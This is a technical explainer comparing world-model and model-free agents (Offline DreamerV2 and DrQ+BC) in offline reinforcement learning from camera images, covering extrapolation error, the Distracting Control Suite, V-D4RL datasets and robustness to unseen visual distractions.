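# Offline Reinforcement Learning from Pixels under Unseen Visual Distractions: World Models and Model-Free Agents Compared

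## Learning to act from recorded images, and what counts as a distraction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, usually by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings made earlier by people or another controller. This suits robots, vehicles and hospitals, where a half-trained agent could hurt someone or every trial costs money. Learning from video is harder because the place where the agent ends up working rarely looks the same as the place in the recordings. The light may differ, someone may have repainted a wall, or the camera may have slipped a few centimetres. Some agents still perform well after such changes and others fail, even though the task is the same.

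### The decision process and the fixed dataset

A simulated walker makes a convenient example. It is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, one of the tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated control problems. At every step the agent applies torques to the joints, the simulator works out where the body goes, and the agent earns reward for staying upright and moving at close to a target speed. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function T(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s,a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

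R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

and the aim is a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. Published scores usually leave out the discount and add up the reward over an episode. A walker that does nearly everything right gets close to 1,000.

An agent that works from pixels receives camera images instead of the state s. A single image does not show how fast a leg is swinging, so the agent must take in several frames at once or carry a memory from one frame to the next.

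The fixed dataset is a list of steps, each with an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. Lu, Ball and colleagues built V-D4RL, a benchmark of such datasets, in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022). They trained a separate controller on joint positions instead of images, let it act at various stages of its training, and recorded the camera images. Their "random" walker data come from uniformly random actions and average 42 points an episode. "Medium" data come from a half-trained controller (440 points) and "expert" data from a fully trained one (970). "Medium-expert" data combine those two sets, and "mixed" data contain all the steps recorded while the controller trained to medium skill (145 points). The basic sets are small, mostly 100,000 steps.

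### Why offline value estimates drift upwards

Copying the recordings can at best match them. To do better, an agent has to judge actions that the recorded controller did not take, and most methods do this with a value function Q(s,a): the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q(s',a')]

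where s' is the next state and a' the action that the policy picks there. A learning algorithm takes a recorded step, computes the right-hand side with its current network, and moves its estimate of the left-hand side towards the result. The recordings contain s'. They need not contain a', because the policy under training picks it.

The network's value estimate for an unfamiliar action is a guess, which may be too high or too low. These errors do harm mainly because the policy is trained to choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that ten unfamiliar torques are each really worth 50 points, and that the network's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 80 on average. The policy learns to prefer that torque, the inflated estimate enters the training target for the previous step, and the error spreads back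 through the whole value function. An agent that could try the torque would fall over and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't test it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and showed how easily it arises. They trained a standard value-learning agent on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot: a deliberately varied one, the live experience of a second agent, and a million steps from an expert. Each time, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that had produced the data. Even with the expert data, the learner soon drifted to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce an experiment in which the return rises and then falls sharply during training, and adding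 data generally did not prevent the fall. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the main offline algorithms as ways of controlling out-of-distribution actions.

Most of these algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower value estimates that the data do not support. Neither measure does much to protect an agent against unfamiliar images. A policy can stay close to the recorded actions only in situations that were recorded, and no recording shows the walker in front of a new background.

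### Encoders, imitation and world models

A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels holds 21,168 numbers, few of which describe the walker's joints. A network called an encoder compresses the image into a short vector, and the policy acts on that vector, so information in the image can mislead the policy only if the encoder keeps it. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) used a typical encoder, with four convolutional layers and an output of 50 numbers.

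What the network keeps from an image depends on how it learns. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, it learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded image by ordinary supervised learning, without using rewards. The weakness of cloning is that errors compound. Levine and colleagues give the standard bound: if a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the recorded states, its mistakes over an episode of H steps can grow as H²ε. If an expert could also label the states the learner reaches, the bound would be Hε. With 500 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound is 250 mistakes and the second is 0.5. These are worst cases, but the cause is general. One mistake can put the agent in a posture that the recordings never show, where the small error rate no longer applies. A changed background takes the agent outside its recordings at the first frame, before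 it has made any mistake.

A model-free agent learns its policy, and usually a value function, directly from the recorded steps, and its encoder learns whatever helps with that. A model-based agent first learns a world model, a network that predicts how an action will change its latent state (the vector that represents the current situation). It then trains its policy on imagined sequences or searches through them for a good action. Its encoder must support prediction, and in many designs the latent state must also contain enough information to redraw the image. Lu and colleagues compared one system of each type, adapted from the model-free DrQ-v2 and the model-based DreamerV2. The model-based system handled unseen distractions better in their experiment, even though having to retain the background to redraw the image would seem to put it at a disadvantage.

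### The state the agent controls and the rest of the picture

Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, give the idea of a distraction a precise form, which they take from *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021). They split the full hidden state z into two parts, z = (s, e). The part s is what the agent controls, for the walker its joint angles and speeds. The part e is exogenous: the current frame of a video playing behind the walker, say, or the colour of its torso. The two parts evolve separately,

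T(z'|z,a) = T(s'|s,a) T_e(e'|e)

and the reward depends on s and a alone. A torque at the hip moves the leg and leaves the video as it was, and nothing in the video can trip the walker. The camera image depends on both parts, which is the whole difficulty.

Something that is independent of the agent's actions is not necessarily a distraction. Islam and colleagues give the example of a robot in a busy street, which can ignore birds in the sky but should not ignore people crossing its path. Both move independently of the robot, but the people affect what it should do, so they do not belong in e. A further assumption is that the hidden state can be recovered from the image. This is harmless when the distraction is a background video, but less so when the camera has moved to where one of the agent's legs hides the other.

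A policy that ignores e chooses the same actions whenever s is the same. How far a given policy falls short of this decides what a distraction costs, as Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, prove. For each way ξ of rendering the scene, they average the policy's response over the images that a state can produce:

π_ξ(a|s) = ∫ π(a|o) O_ξ(do|s)

Here O_ξ gives the probability of each image o in state s. The result is an ordinary policy on the hidden state, and its return equals that of the pixel policy under the same rendering. So when a new background lowers the score, the whole drop comes from the agent acting differently in the same physical states. The proof covers only policies that react to the current observation. For an agent with memory, the history of states would have to replace s.

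Training does not force a policy to ignore e. For example, if every recording shows the walker against the same blue sky, an encoder may learn to locate the leg by finding whatever is not that blue. This rule fails when the walker is in front of a brick wall, but more recordings with the same sky would not reveal the problem because the rule works on all of them.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) analyse this problem for a linear controller that receives the true state twice, once through a fixed set of features and once through decorative features that differ from level to level. With a single training level, a controller can put weight α on the fixed features and 1 − α on the decorative ones, and it behaves the same on that level for every α. Only α = 1 generalises to a new level. They prove that gradient descent does not remove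 the decorative part in a one-step version of the problem. They also found the effect in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where agents relied on the on-screen timer and passing clouds, both of which track progress through the level. An agent that received only the scoreboard still reached the training target. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised one network's score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 and another's from 1,130 to 1,250. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the problem in terms borrowed from supervised learning, saying that few of the many policies that fit the data capture the mechanism.

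The clouds in Sonic move because Sonic moves, so they are not strictly exogenous. Even an independent background can still become correlated with the right action, either by chance in a small dataset or through the way people assemble a large one. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such correlations in pooled robot data to sub-datasets that each vary little but differ greatly from one another. In the simulated benchmarks, the recorded controllers read joint positions, so the background cannot influence their actions. *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses this to render every recording twice, with and without distractions. The actions match exactly, so any difference in score must come from how a method handles the images.

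### Familiar distractions, new examples and new kinds

Three different experiments are called distraction tests. Suppose the walker's recordings contain four background videos. If the same four play during the test, the experiment measures whether the agent can learn amid clutter, and an agent that has memorised the four videos will pass. If a fifth video from the same collection plays, the agent must have learned something about backgrounds in general to pass, though it at least saw backgrounds vary during training. If the camera moves during the test but never moved in any recording, nothing in the data shows that camera position is irrelevant, so any robustness must come from the agent's architecture, its training objective or the way its designers altered the images.

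Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish tests on identical environments, on new ones from the same distribution and on ones from a different distribution. Other papers use these terms more loosely. *Segment to Focus* takes its training and test backgrounds from separate parts of one video collection, and *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) does the same with driving videos. Both call this out-of-distribution evaluation, although the test backgrounds come from the same kind of video as the training ones. An "unseen distraction" is one that appears in no training image, so the term includes both the fifth video and the moved camera. A claim of robustness to unseen distractions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what varied in training. Lu and colleagues trained on a mixture of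 clean images and images with distractions of one severity, then tested on other distractions of the same severity, which is a much milder test than one that follows training on clean images alone.

Unlike a pure distraction, a change in dynamics can change the right action. Lu and colleagues also tested walkers with longer or shorter legs, which move differently when the same torque is applied in the same posture. This changes the transition function T(s'|s,a), so an agent that ignored the difference would be making a mistake. Real deployments mix distractions with changes in dynamics. Rain, for example, alters both what a car's camera records and how its tyres grip.

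### The Distracting Control Suite

Most of the early evidence on distractions, including the V-D4RL comparison, rests on a benchmark that Stone and colleagues published in 2021. It takes six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including the walker, and changes the images in three ways without altering the physics. It replaces the background with videos from the public DAVIS 2017 collection, shifts the colour of every body in the scene, and varies the camera's tilt, its distance from the agent and its position around it. In the static setting, the simulator samples these changes once per episode. In the dynamic setting, the video plays and the colours and camera view change gradually during the episode.

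A number between 0 and 1 sets the severity of the colour and camera changes, and the number of videos does the same for backgrounds. The two standard levels, easy and medium, use 0.1 and 0.2, which works out as follows:

| Distraction | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 videos | 8 videos |
| Colour shift, as a share of each channel's range | up to 0.1 | up to 0.2 |
| Camera azimuth, elevation and roll | up to 9° each | up to 18° each |
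| Camera distance, relative to the original | 0.95 to 1.15 | 0.90 to 1.30 |

Lu and colleagues work with three levels instead: low, moderate and high.

Some distractions do much more harm than others, so a single figure for "robustness to distractions" hides these differences. Stone and colleagues trained several model-free agents on clean images (online, not from fixed data), then added one distraction at a time. The best agents lost half their score at a severity of 0.6 for colour changes, but at only 0.2 for camera changes. For backgrounds, blending less than 10 per cent new video into the original sky was enough, a change a person would barely notice. Five years later, Cherepanov and colleagues found a similar order in a simple platform game. New backgrounds and lighting effects often caused complete failure, while changing the look of the agent's own body did comparatively little harm.

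### Retained return

Retained return, which is an agent's score under a distraction divided by its score without it, helps compare agents of different skill. Stone and colleagues report a similar ratio, but they retrain the method with the distraction present. For one of their better methods, in the dynamic setting at medium severity, the ratios were 0.52 for the camera, 0.91 for colour and 0.83 for the background. If the harms were independent, the ratio with all three distractions together would be the product of these, 0.39, but it was 0.13.

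Even 0.13 flatters the method. As a floor, Stone and colleagues also ran agents whose camera pointed backwards, away from anything relevant, and at this level the ordinary agents barely beat the blind ones. The trouble is that zero is the wrong baseline. A walker that flails at random still collects about 42 points. Take two agents that a new background reduces to exactly that, one with a clean score of 900 and the other with 300. Both have lost everything they learned, yet the stronger agent "retains" 5 per cent and the weaker one 14. The remedy is to subtract the random policy's score above and below the line:

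corrected retained return = (distracted − random) / (clean − random)

Both agents then get zero. The same random score is used for both terms, because a policy that doesn't use the image scores the same whatever the image shows. The correction matters for the walker but hardly for the cheetah, another simulated runner, because random actions earn the cheetah fewer than 7 points. The corrected score can also be negative. Some of the walkers that Stone and colleagues trained under medium static distractions scored about 25, less than random actions earn in the V-D4RL data.

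The corrected ratio should still be reported with the raw scores. An agent with a clean score of 50 on the walker has only 8 points to lose, so its ratio is mostly noise. Kirk and colleagues similarly note that a random policy shows no generalisation gap. The return can also mislead. In the platform game, Cherepanov and colleagues found that under some visual changes the agent kept moving forward but no longer finished the level.

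## The two agents in the first comparison: Offline DreamerV2 and DrQ+BC

Both agents in the 2022 comparison started out as online agents that learned from images by trial and error. Lu and colleagues changed each one only as much as a fixed dataset required. They gave DreamerV2 a penalty for imagined situations that its world model can't predict reliably, and called the result Offline DreamerV2 (Offline DV2). They gave DrQ-v2 a cloning term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and called the result DrQ+BC. Both agents still process images in almost the same way as the originals, so any difference in how they cope with a new background comes mainly from the original designs and the data.

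### The recurrent state-space model

DreamerV2 infers speeds from a memory that it carries from one frame to the next. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, describe the network that does this, a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state has two parts. The deterministic part h is the memory, a vector that a recurrent network computes from the previous latent state and action. The stochastic part z is a set of discrete variables whose values the model draws from a probability distribution. Each step runs as follows:

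memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

prior: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

posterior: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

The prior is a prediction of z from the memory alone, while the posterior also uses the new camera image x_t. For the walker, the prior might put the swinging foot just above the ground, and the posterior would correct this if the image showed that the foot had already landed. Imagined sequences have no images, so the model uses the prior.

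Two further networks take h_t and z_t as input. One redraws the camera image and the other predicts the reward. (DreamerV2 also predicts whether the episode is about to end, which matters in many games but not for a walker whose episodes all have the same length.) Training minimises the sum

−ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) + KL[q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)]

which consists of a reconstruction loss, a reward loss and a KL loss. The model treats every pixel value as normally distributed with a variance of 1, so up to a constant the reconstruction loss is half the squared error, added up over the whole image. Offline DreamerV2 works with colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. The sum therefore runs over 12,288 numbers, while the reward loss concerns just one. An error in the sky costs as much as an equal error in the walker's knee. If all the recordings share one background, the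 network that redraws the image can store it in its own weights, and the latent state can do without it. If the backgrounds differ, the latent state has to carry some information about them.

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) loss measures how far the posterior departs from the prior. For example, if the prior, based on memory alone, gives each of a variable's two possible values a probability of 50 per cent, and the posterior, which also uses the image, gives them 90 and 10, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the prior had already been 90 and 10. Reducing the KL loss trains the prior to predict what the image will show. It also discourages the posterior from using more information from the image than necessary, which Hafner and colleagues credit with making the model more robust to unfamiliar inputs. To avoid pulling good posteriors towards a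 badly trained prior, they give the prior a weight of 0.8 in this loss and the posterior 0.2.

### Learning a policy in imagination

Online, DreamerV2 cycles through collecting data, training its world model and training its policy. For the offline version, Lu and colleagues replaced this cycle with two phases, 800 passes of model training followed by 2,400 of policy training. They normalised these counts across algorithms. The world model is fixed during the second phase, so the policy does not influence the encoder, which learns only from the reconstruction, reward and KL losses.

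Each imagined sequence starts from a latent state that the model inferred from recorded images. The policy picks an action, the prior supplies the next latent state, and the reward network predicts the reward. This repeats for five actions, after which a critic estimates the remaining return. The policy learns to maximise a weighted average of the returns calculated by using the critic's estimate from earlier or later steps in the sequence. For continuous torques, DreamerV2 computes how a small change in each action would alter the predicted return and adjusts the policy accordingly. This is efficient, but it also steers the policy towards states and actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

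The online agent imagines 15 actions ahead. Lu and colleagues cut this to five because an offline agent never gets fresh data to correct a flawed prediction, and the errors build up along the sequence. Every action lasts two simulator steps, so five of them cover ten steps of a 1,000-step episode, and the critic has to account for the rest. With 15 actions, scores fell by 16 per cent on average over the walker and cheetah datasets. With only two they fell by 6 per cent, probably because such short sequences hardly leave the recorded situations. They also raised the number of sequences per training batch from 16 to 64. (One sentence in the paper gives 16 as the final choice, but the main scores are those for 64.)

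### The disagreement penalty

A shorter horizon doesn't stop the policy from seeking out the model's errors, so Lu and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the imagined reward. They train seven networks, instead of one, to predict the distribution of z from the memory. The networks tend to agree about situations that the data cover well and to differ elsewhere, where each extrapolates in its own way. The reward becomes

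r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ Σ_k (μ_k(s,a) − μ*(s,a))²

where μ_k is the prediction of network k, μ* is the average over the seven, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose three networks each predict one number: 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.3 and the squared deviations sum to 0.02, so with a weight of 10 the penalty is 0.2. If the predicted reward was 0.8, the policy receives 0.6. Had the predictions been 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, the penalty would have been only 0.002. The policy can therefore still choose a movement on which the networks disagree, but only if the model predicts clearly more reward for it.

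In theory, if the penalty were at least as large as the harm done by the model's true error, the penalised return would be a lower bound on the real return, so a policy that did well in imagination would also do well in the simulator. Computing the true error requires access to the real dynamics, so the agent uses the disagreement among its seven networks as an estimate. But networks trained on the same narrow data can all be wrong in the same way, and Lu and colleagues found the penalty uninformative on expert data. They used a penalty weight of 10 in most cases, 3 on random data and 8 on the walker's mixed data. Someone with a real robot would have to choose that weight without testing the resulting policies.

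Like other offline safeguards, the penalty does not directly protect the agent against unseen distractions. It affects the agent only during training, when every imagined sequence starts from a recorded image.

### DrQ-v2 and its two critics

DrQ-v2 has no memory and does not predict future images or states. Instead, the agent receives the three most recent frames at once, each a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021, *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*). A small convolutional encoder turns the stack into a vector h, which is the input to the policy and to two value networks, the critics.

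In training, the agent first moves the images at random by a few pixels. It then computes a target for the critics from three recorded rewards and an estimate of what follows:

y = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + γ³ min(Q₁(h_{t+3}, a'), Q₂(h_{t+3}, a'))

Here a' is the action that the current policy picks three steps later, with a little noise added. Training moves both critics' estimates towards y, and slowly updated copies of the critics compute the estimates on the right-hand side.

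Taking the lower of the two estimates counters the upward drift of offline values. In the earlier example of ten unfamiliar torques, each worth 50 points, a single critic's highest estimate averaged about 80. If two critics make independent errors and the agent uses the lower estimate for each torque, the highest of the ten averages about 64, which is still too high. In practice the critics share an encoder and learn from the same recordings, so their errors partly coincide and the improvement is smaller.

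### The cloning term

Lu and colleagues therefore borrowed a remedy from TD3+BC, an agent that works on joint positions instead of images. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced it as the smallest change that would make an ordinary online method work offline, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches it as a simple and strong baseline. The policy of DrQ+BC maximises

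w Q(h, π(h)) − (π(h) − a)²

averaged over the recorded steps, where a is the recorded action and π(h) the one that the policy proposes. The weight w is 2.5 divided by the mean absolute Q-value in the current batch.

Without this division, the balance between the two terms would depend on the scale of the rewards. If the mean absolute Q-value is 50, w is 0.05. An action whose Q-value is 4 points higher than the recorded action's then gains 0.2. This offsets a squared deviation of up to 0.2, which is equivalent to changing a single torque by about 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. If all rewards were ten times larger, the Q-values would grow tenfold, w would shrink to a tenth, and the policy would make the same choice. Lu and colleagues tried 1.5 and 3.5 in place of 2.5 and saw no noticeable benefit.

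In DrQ+BC, only the critics' loss trains the encoder. The policy loss, including the cloning term, updates only the policy network. Training therefore encourages the encoder to retain the background only if it helps to predict the return, but doesn't push the encoder to discard it if every recording shows the same one. Plain behavioural cloning, as Lu and colleagues ran it, uses the same policy network but trains the encoder with the imitation loss.

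### What a pixel shift teaches

The agent shifts each image by padding every side with four pixels that repeat the edge, then cutting out a random window of the original size. This moves the content by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically, almost 5 per cent of the image's width. The agent also smooths the result lightly. Since the recorded action and reward stay the same, the encoder learns to respond the same way wherever the scene sits within that range. This should help if a camera has turned very slightly to one side, because all parts of its picture then shift by roughly the same amount.

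The random shift does not prepare the encoder for most other distractions. It moves the walker and background together and leaves their colours unchanged. No training image shows the walker in another colour or in front of another scene, so the encoder is not trained to ignore these changes. Nor is it trained to ignore brighter light, a tilted or closer camera, or a camera that has moved around the walker, which changes how the legs overlap. Other augmentations address some of these distractions. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (2022) treats the random shift, colour jitter (random changes of colour) and overlay (blending in another picture) as separate methods, and notes that a sizeable gap to its test scenes remains even after augmentation.

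DrQ-v2 probably benefits from shifts for some reason other than robustness to them. In the DeepMind Control Suite the camera follows the body, so there is little displacement to become robust to. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) reports an online experiment with the cheetah in which training without shifts made no consistent progress. An agent that used them for the first 500,000 steps and then stopped did slightly better than one that kept them. This suggests that the shifts mainly prevent instability early in training. Knowing that an agent uses data augmentation therefore tells us little about how it will react to a new background, unless we also know which augmentation.

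### The V-D4RL datasets

Lu and colleagues chose three bodies of increasing difficulty: the planar walker, the cheetah, which earns more the faster it runs, and a humanoid with 21 joints that has to walk. For each body, they recorded the five kinds of data described earlier for the walker, from random to expert. They saved the controller every 10,000 frames during training and used the first version that consistently scored above 500 as the medium controller. The medium-expert sets have twice the default 100,000 steps. The mixed sets have 200,000 steps for the cheetah and 600,000 for the humanoid, whose controllers took longer to reach medium skill.

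The datasets differ in variety as well as in skill. Returns in the walker's expert data have a standard deviation of only 12 points, compared with 156 in the mixed data, because the mixed recordings range from early falls to episodes with over 600 points. The random data are harder to learn from than one might expect, because episodes do not end when the walker falls over, so most of the images show it lying on the ground.

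The controller that collected the data acted on joint positions. When Lu and colleagues instead collected data with an online DrQ-v2 agent, which learns from images, the tasks became much easier for all agents. They suggest that a controller that learns from images may produce movements in which the limbs hide each other less. Recordings made by people or by systems with extra sensors may also be harder to learn from for an agent that has only camera images.

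### Scores without distractions

The following table gives the average return, plus or minus one standard deviation, over six training runs with different random seeds. A perfect episode has a return of 1,000.

| Dataset | Average in the data | Offline DreamerV2 | DrQ+BC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 42 | 287 ± 130 | 55 ± 9 | 20 ± 2 |
| Walker, mixed | 145 | 565 ± 181 | 287 ± 69 | 165 ± 43 |
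| Walker, medium | 440 | 341 ± 197 | 468 ± 23 | 409 ± 31 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 704 | 439 ± 344 | 864 ± 56 | 477 ± 39 |
| Walker, expert | 970 | 48 ± 6 | 684 ± 75 | 915 ± 39 |
| Cheetah, random | 7 | 317 ± 27 | 58 ± 6 | 0 ± 0 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 191 | 616 ± 10 | 448 ± 36 | 250 ± 36 |
| Cheetah, medium | 524 | 172 ± 35 | 530 ± 30 | 516 ± 14 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 707 | 104 ± 35 | 506 ± 82 | 575 ± 63 |
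| Cheetah, expert | 891 | 109 ± 32 | 345 ± 83 | 674 ± 68 |

Offline DreamerV2 clearly leads on random and mixed data. From random walker data, it learned a policy whose return is almost seven times the average in its training data. Random data show the results of many different torques, which is what training a world model requires, and the policy does not have to imitate any of them. Cloning uniformly random torques with a squared-error loss teaches a policy to apply no torque, which is presumably why the cloned cheetah scores zero. DrQ+BC's cloning term also pulls its policy toward zero torque.

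On expert data the order is reversed. Cloning comes first, and the world-model agent earns 48 points with the walker, about as much as random actions do. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the data. A model trained only on near-perfect walking has no basis for predicting what a clumsy movement leads to. A second set of results, on walker data from the makers of LOMPO, an earlier offline agent with a world model, supports their explanation. Returns in LOMPO's expert data average 921, only a little lower than in the first expert dataset, but their standard deviation is 82 instead of 12. Offline DreamerV2 reached 594 ± 266 on this more varied data, so the high skill in the recordings was not the main obstacle.

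DrQ+BC is at its best when good recordings are mixed with worse ones, as in the walker's medium-expert data. If the medium and expert controllers apply different torques in similar postures, cloning with a squared-error loss averages the two, and the result may suit neither way of walking. DrQ+BC can favor the better action because its critics estimate which one leads to more reward. When Lu and colleagues mixed random and expert data instead, cloning did reasonably well with the cheetah, probably because random and expert actions lead to such different postures that there was little to average.

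The cheetah results fit this summary less well. On the medium-expert data, cloning scored higher than DrQ+BC, though the spreads overlap. With 500,000 steps of data the order reversed, as DrQ+BC rose to 791 and cloning to 696. Over the eight walker and cheetah datasets other than the mixed ones, cloning averaged 448 points at the default size and DrQ+BC 439. At 500,000 steps, cloning averaged 497 and DrQ+BC 581, while Offline DreamerV2 rose from 227 to 323. A ranking from the small datasets therefore may not hold on larger ones.

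No agent learned to make the humanoid walk. The best score was 188, from behavioral cloning on the mixed data, and Offline DreamerV2 never scored above 2. Only the two easier bodies are therefore left for tests with distractions.

### Reliability and training cost

The variation between runs matters to anyone who can train an agent only once. On walker medium-expert data, Offline DreamerV2 averages 439 with a standard deviation of 344, so some runs produced a competent walker and others a nearly useless one. Without a simulator, it would be hard to tell which one a given run had produced. DrQ+BC's standard deviation on the same data is 56. Offline DreamerV2's scores vary much less on cheetah, even where they are low.

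Offline DreamerV2 took 10 hours to train on 100,000 steps with one V100, a data-centre graphics processor that was already several years old in 2022. DrQ+BC took 1.6 hours. About six of the ten hours went into training the world model, and this time grows in proportion to the dataset. At 500,000 steps, DrQ+BC needed 8 hours, while the world model alone would need about 30 on the same schedule. Stopping earlier does not solve the problem, because on a random dataset of 400,000 steps the score kept rising, and the runs became more alike, until the full 800 passes. The long training time was a handicap in 2022 because the model-free agent could use more data.

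### Later agents

DrQ-v2 is still widely used, and *V-Simba* (2026) calls it the de facto architecture for many recent agents that learn from images. DreamerV2 has had two successors. DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data, and its performance still depends mostly on the self-supervised training of its world model. Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first to collect them purely from recordings. It has 2 billion parameters and outperformed agents based on behavioral cloning. It shows that a world-model agent can learn offline from far larger and more varied data than V-D4RL offers. The diamond challenge does not test unseen distractions, though, because each episode's new landscape is still within the same game.

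*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) drops image reconstruction. Its world model predicts only latent states, rewards and values, and the agent searches through short predicted sequences before each action. It outperformed earlier agents across 104 online tasks, using the same settings for all of them.

Tests of these successors tend to cover either offline learning or unseen distractions. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and DrQ-v2 on clean scenes, then tested them on seven kinds of unseen distraction, but the training was online. Over six control tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 635 points, DrQ-v2 626 and TD-MPC2 599. One task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, greatly lowered DreamerV3's average. On the other five, DreamerV3 averaged 709 and DrQ-v2 607. DreamerV3's lead there is moderate, and TD-MPC2, which also has a world model, has no such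 lead over DrQ-v2.

In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on fixed recordings, but their test with unseen image noise and colour changes covers only their own model and DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a pretrained vision network. The test also measures how closely the predicted images match the real ones, not whether the robot completes its task.

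Newer model-free methods have improved on DrQ+BC but have not filled this gap. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReBRAC and found that only ReBRAC did notably better than behavioral cloning on average across the V-D4RL datasets. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a method that consistently beats DrQ+BC and roughly matches ReBRAC on the walker and cheetah tasks. Both papers used only the datasets without distractions.

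## The 2022 distraction test: results, explanation and weaknesses

Robots that work day and night record scenes that look very different, even if the robots move in much the same way. Lu and colleagues hoped that an agent trained on such varied recordings would learn to separate its task from the surroundings. They tested a simple version of this by mixing clean and distracted recordings in different proportions, then placing the trained agents in scenes that the recordings never showed. Offline DreamerV2, which has a world model, kept much of its performance in these new scenes, while the model-free DrQ+BC lost nearly all of it. However, the two agents had different tasks and data, so the world model may not be the reason for the difference.

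### The set-up

The test used a dataset chosen to suit each agent. Offline DreamerV2 learned from 100,000 steps of random walker data, and DrQ+BC learned from a million steps of medium-expert cheetah data. The distracted recordings were the same kinds of data, generated again and rendered with distractions from the Distracting Control Suite.

Distracted images made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a training set, at low, moderate or high severity. Each severity had one distraction for training (A) and another for testing only (B). Each trained agent was tested in the clean scene, under A and under B. The appendix suggests that A was a single fixed distraction. If so, an agent trained on 50 per cent distracted images had seen two scenes, the clean one and the one with A, while an agent trained on 100 per cent had seen only the one with A. An agent trained on no distracted images had seen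 only the clean scene.

The table gives returns averaged over six training runs, on a scale where a perfect episode earns 1,000. It leaves out the 25 and 75 per cent mixtures.

| Severity | Share of A in training | Offline DreamerV2 (walker): clean | A | B | DrQ+BC (cheetah): clean | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 287 | 259 | 200 | 791 | 5 | 11 |
| Low | 50% | 225 | 160 | 177 | 723 | 822 | 85 |
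| Low | 100% | 294 | 297 | 186 | 42 | 866 | 45 |
| Moderate | 0% | 287 | 210 | 151 | 791 | 2 | 9 |
| Moderate | 50% | 198 | 205 | 112 | 680 | 836 | 34 |
| Moderate | 100% | 201 | 229 | 155 | 9 | 867 | 20 |
| High | 0% | 287 | 141 | 107 | 791 | 1 | 5 |
| High | 50% | 107 | 191 | 60 | 667 | 825 | 11 |
| High | 100% | 32 | 254 | 52 | 4 | 861 | 9 |

### Agents that trained on clean images alone

The rows with no distracted images give the simplest comparison. Under distraction B at low severity, Offline DreamerV2 fell from 287 points to 200 and so retained 70 per cent. DrQ+BC fell from 791 to 11, or about 1 per cent. Some of these points take no skill, because random actions earn 42 points with the walker and 7 with the cheetah. After subtracting them, the world-model agent's figure is

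(200 − 42) / (287 − 42) = 0.64

and the same calculation at the other severities gives:

| Retained return under B | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DreamerV2 | 70% | 53% | 37% |
| Offline DreamerV2, corrected | 64% | 44% | 26% |
| DrQ+BC | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| DrQ+BC, corrected | 0.6% | 0.3% | −0.2% |

The correction matters most at high severity, where it lowers the world-model agent's figure by 11 percentage points. DrQ+BC's negative value means that its cheetah did slightly worse than one moving at random. This can happen because a cheetah stuck in one posture earns less reward than a randomly moving one that sometimes lurches forward.

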